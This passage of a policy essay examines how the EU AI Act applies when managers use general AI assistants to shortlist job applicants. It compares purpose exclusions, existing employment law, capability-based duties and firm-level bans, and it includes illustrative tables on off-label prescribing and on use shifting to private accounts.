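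This stretches a statement about human oversight, as a summary on Mondaq shows, into one about who chose the purpose. Article 25 already covers users who change a system's purpose. The premise is also doubtful, because if the provider has properly excluded hiring, a single forbidden prompt may leave nobody with a high-risk provider's duties. The premise still has some force as a complaint about the law. A machine sorted 40 people, and it is odd that nobody should owe them the protections the Act requires for such sorting.

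The usual objection to the presumption is that both of a provider's options for responding to it are bad. According to Nannini and colleagues, the provider can either restrict the product's purpose, by contract and by technical means, or design for the most demanding use it can foresee. Restricting the purpose may just add a paragraph to the terms of service that managers don't read. Designing for the most demanding use would impose the duties of a hiring system on a product that people mostly use to write letters.

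Those duties fit a general assistant badly. The Act requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. As Wang and colleagues explain, the developer of a system with one task can test it on past cases with known outcomes. An assistant has no single task, and a request to pick the best five of 40 applicants has no known right answer to test against.

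Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act also requires information about how a system performs for specific people. Models with the same overall accuracy often disagree about individuals, so an applicant's rejection may depend on which of several equally good models the developer happened to choose. The researchers recommend that providers train comparable models and show customers how often those models disagree about a person. A recruitment vendor with a small model could do this, but the maker of a general assistant could not realistically train its largest model several times to measure how much the assessments of job applicants vary.

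The manager could run a crude test by asking the assistant for her shortlist ten times, with the CVs in a different order each time. If one applicant appears on all ten lists and another on four, the second applicant's chances depend largely on luck.

A better answer to the objection would be to make exclusions testable. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) asks for more precise, testable statements of intended purpose, including for generative systems. Ferrario mainly asks when an updated system still counts as the same system, which depends partly on its purpose, but the recommendation is useful here too. A regulator can test whether an assistant declines to rank job applicants and still ranks suppliers' bids, but not whether it is "for office productivity". The regulator could then accept an exclusion only if the provider publishes both error rates and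 keeps them below a set limit.

Keeping general assistants out of personnel decisions would probably split the market. A provider could sell an ordinary assistant that declines to judge applicants and workers, and a separate recruitment version that meets the high-risk duties. The manager's ordinary assistant would decline to name her five best candidates and refer her to HR. She could still get her summaries unless the provider blocked those too, which would cause more wrongful refusals in ordinary work.

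For products like ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office would have to check these claims. It had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units that also had other work. Gardhouse and colleagues put its base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $241,000 to $422,000 at the European offices of leading AI companies. Such an office would find it easier to run a standard test on each assistant than to check every provider's terms, advertisements and sample prompts for consistency.

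If the Court of Justice rejected the presumption, the European Commission could not restore it on its own. The Commission says its delegated powers cover the list of high-risk uses and the conditions for exemption. Changing the definition of intended purpose would require new legislation.

### Leaving it to the law on decisions

Gardhouse and colleagues would also rely more on existing law, such as contract law and tort law (the law on compensation for harm). They note that the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue, although people can complain to a national authority or bring a claim under other EU law. Discrimination and data protection law do give that right, as does much of the law on dismissal. Discrimination and dismissal law also apply whatever tool the manager used, so lawmakers don't have to define AI or predict future products.

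This approach protects workers better than applicants. In much of Europe an employer has to justify a dismissal if the worker challenges it, but a rejected applicant can seldom demand reasons. If challenged, a manager who let an assistant pick four of twelve people for redundancy would have to explain the criteria to a court or tribunal, and the assistant's choice would not count as a criterion.

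Lawmakers could extend the duty to give reasons so that it covers hiring decisions, whether or not the employer used AI. The manager would then have to give 35 explanations. She has none of her own because she never opened the CVs, but the assistant could write 35 plausible ones in a minute.

The duty would still be useful if applicants could dispute the reasons they were given. Someone who learns that she was denied an interview for lack of management experience can point to the line in her CV that shows six years of it. She doesn't need to prove, or even suspect, that AI was involved. The burden would be heavy for employers with thousands of applicants per vacancy, who would have to answer them all and would probably use AI to do it.

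This is the least ambitious position because it allows assistants in personnel decisions and requires only that the employer can defend the result. It is also the only one that treats the manager's shortlist and her summaries alike without having to distinguish between them.

### Attaching duties to capability

Lawmakers could instead regulate what a model can do, whatever its intended use. During the negotiations over the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed public disclosures for all foundation models, the large models that companies build other products on, regardless of risk category (Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*). The final Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to the most capable ones. The code of practice for these models lists four risks that every provider must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful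 manipulation.

Unfair hiring is not among the four. California and New York have laws that apply according to the developer's characteristics, such as its size, so uses don't have to be classified. Gardhouse and colleagues object that these laws miss capable agents from smaller companies. The laws also would not help the 35 applicants, because they cover the safety of the most advanced models, not how employers choose staff.

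Still, this approach has an advantage the others lack. If a provider makes its model less biased when comparing CVs, the improvement reaches every employer that uses the model, as well as the manager who opens a private account on her phone. Few firms supply the leading models, so regulators would have few to supervise.

Wang and colleagues accept rules about the technology as a last resort, under three conditions. Rules about use must be demonstrably impractical, the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits must outweigh the costs. One candidate they give is a rule requiring image generators to have filters against intimate images of real people.

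A rule that models must not rank people would fail this test. Rules about use are hard to enforce on private accounts, but managers also reject people unfairly without AI, and enforcing the rule inside the model would interfere with some legitimate work.

Two smaller duties look more defensible. The law could require providers to run matched-CV tests on each new model and publish the results, which would cost them little and would not interfere with legitimate uses. It could also require them to offer business customers a setting that blocks judgements about applicants and workers and logs attempts to obtain them. Microsoft's block in Teams meetings shows that a provider can build a similar control, though perhaps not how well it would work in ordinary chats. The setting would help employers enforce a ban that otherwise exists only in the staff handbook. It would not cover assistants that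 managers use on their own phones, where only the bias tests might help.

### Why doctors may depart from the purpose

A company needs approval to sell a drug for a particular condition and generally may not advertise it for other conditions, but doctors may lawfully prescribe it for them, which is known as off-label use. This freedom is tolerable because of safeguards around the doctor. Managers lack most of those safeguards, so off-label prescribing does not show that the AI Act should leave them equally free.

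| Safeguard | Doctor prescribing off-label | Manager shortlisting with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | An authority has assessed the drug for at least one use | None |
| Licence | The doctor needs one and can lose it | None |
| Liability | The patient can sue over negligent treatment | Applicants can sue the employer on limited grounds, mainly discrimination |
| Record | Prescription and medical notes | The chat, if she used the firm's account |
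| Knowledge | The patient normally knows about the drug and can refuse it | The applicants don't know |
| Loyalty | The doctor must act in the patient's interest | The manager acts for the firm |
| Feedback | The doctor may see whether the patient improves | She never learns how the other 35 would have done |

Approval matters even when a doctor prescribes a drug off-label. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, notes that clinical testing for the US Food and Drug Administration examines both whether a product works and whether it does harm. The doctor therefore starts with a drug that works for something, at a known dose and with known side effects, whereas no authority has assessed the manager's assistant for any use.

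Some of the missing safeguards would be easy to supply. The record is the simplest, because the firm's own account can produce one automatically. Coglianese and Crum point to surgery, where licensing surgeons and keeping records of their instruments help control versatile tools. Nobody is likely to license line managers, but a firm can decide which staff may use AI to assess applicants, train those staff, and withdraw permission from anyone who misuses it. Once the firm knows that AI is being used, it can also easily tell applicants.

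A doctor who prescribes a drug for an unapproved use is supposed to be acting for the patient who takes the risk, whereas a manager who uses a general AI assistant to screen applicants saves her own time at their risk. Training won't change that. Off-label prescribing also gives some patients a treatment for which no company has paid for trials, and they may have no other, while the manager could read the CVs herself. The comparison with medicine therefore supports a limited permission for trained staff who keep records and inform applicants, but not a general permission for anyone who is hiring and has access to an assistant.

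### Bans and private accounts

All these proposals depend on what managers do when their firm forbids them to use an assistant for personnel decisions. *Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies* (2024) observes that employees can use tools like ChatGPT without waiting for their organisation to introduce them, which makes central control difficult. Nobody seems to have measured how much use a strict ban shifts to private accounts, so employers have to rely on assumptions.

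Suppose a firm fills 100 vacancies a year, and its managers use the company assistant to shortlist candidates for 60 of them. The firm then bans the practice and installs a filter, but 10 of the 60 shortlists still get past it. Managers make some of the other 50 on private accounts, which leave the firm no record, and make the rest without AI. The table shows how many times worse the private-account shortlists would have to be than those made with the company assistant to cancel out the benefit of the ban.

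| Shortlists that move to private accounts | Shortlists made without AI because of the ban | Ban does net harm if a private shortlist is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 10 times as bad |
| 20 | 30 | 2.5 times as bad |
| 40 | 10 | 1.25 times as bad |

The last column shows 50 (the fall in shortlists made with the company assistant) divided by the number that move to private accounts. The ban is almost certainly worthwhile if few managers switch, but if most do, its main effect is that the firm loses its records. The calculation overstates the ban's benefit because it treats shortlists made without AI as harmless, when managers also discriminate without AI.

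An approved recruitment tool that keeps logs could draw some of those managers back. It would give them a lawful way to save time, and they would more easily accept a refusal from the ordinary assistant if it included a link to a tool that works. But the approved tool has to be nearly as quick as a general assistant. A manager whose deadline is tomorrow will probably use her phone if she has to book a session with HR for next week. Introducing the tool office by office would show whether it reduces the use of private accounts, if managers report that use honestly.

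The AI Act gives employers a poor incentive, because it is cheaper to ban AI from hiring and not check closely whether staff comply than to provide a recruitment tool that everyone can inspect. From December 2027, a firm that provides such a tool will have a deployer's duties of oversight, record-keeping and notice. A firm that only bans AI from hiring probably won't have these duties if its assistant's provider has excluded that use.

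Legislators could correct this by refusing to accept an unenforced ban as a defence, and by giving some credit to employers that offer an approved tool and check a sample of their vacancies. They would need to do this before requiring a firm to tell applicants about any shortlist it discovers was made in breach of the ban, because that duty alone would give the firm another reason not to check.
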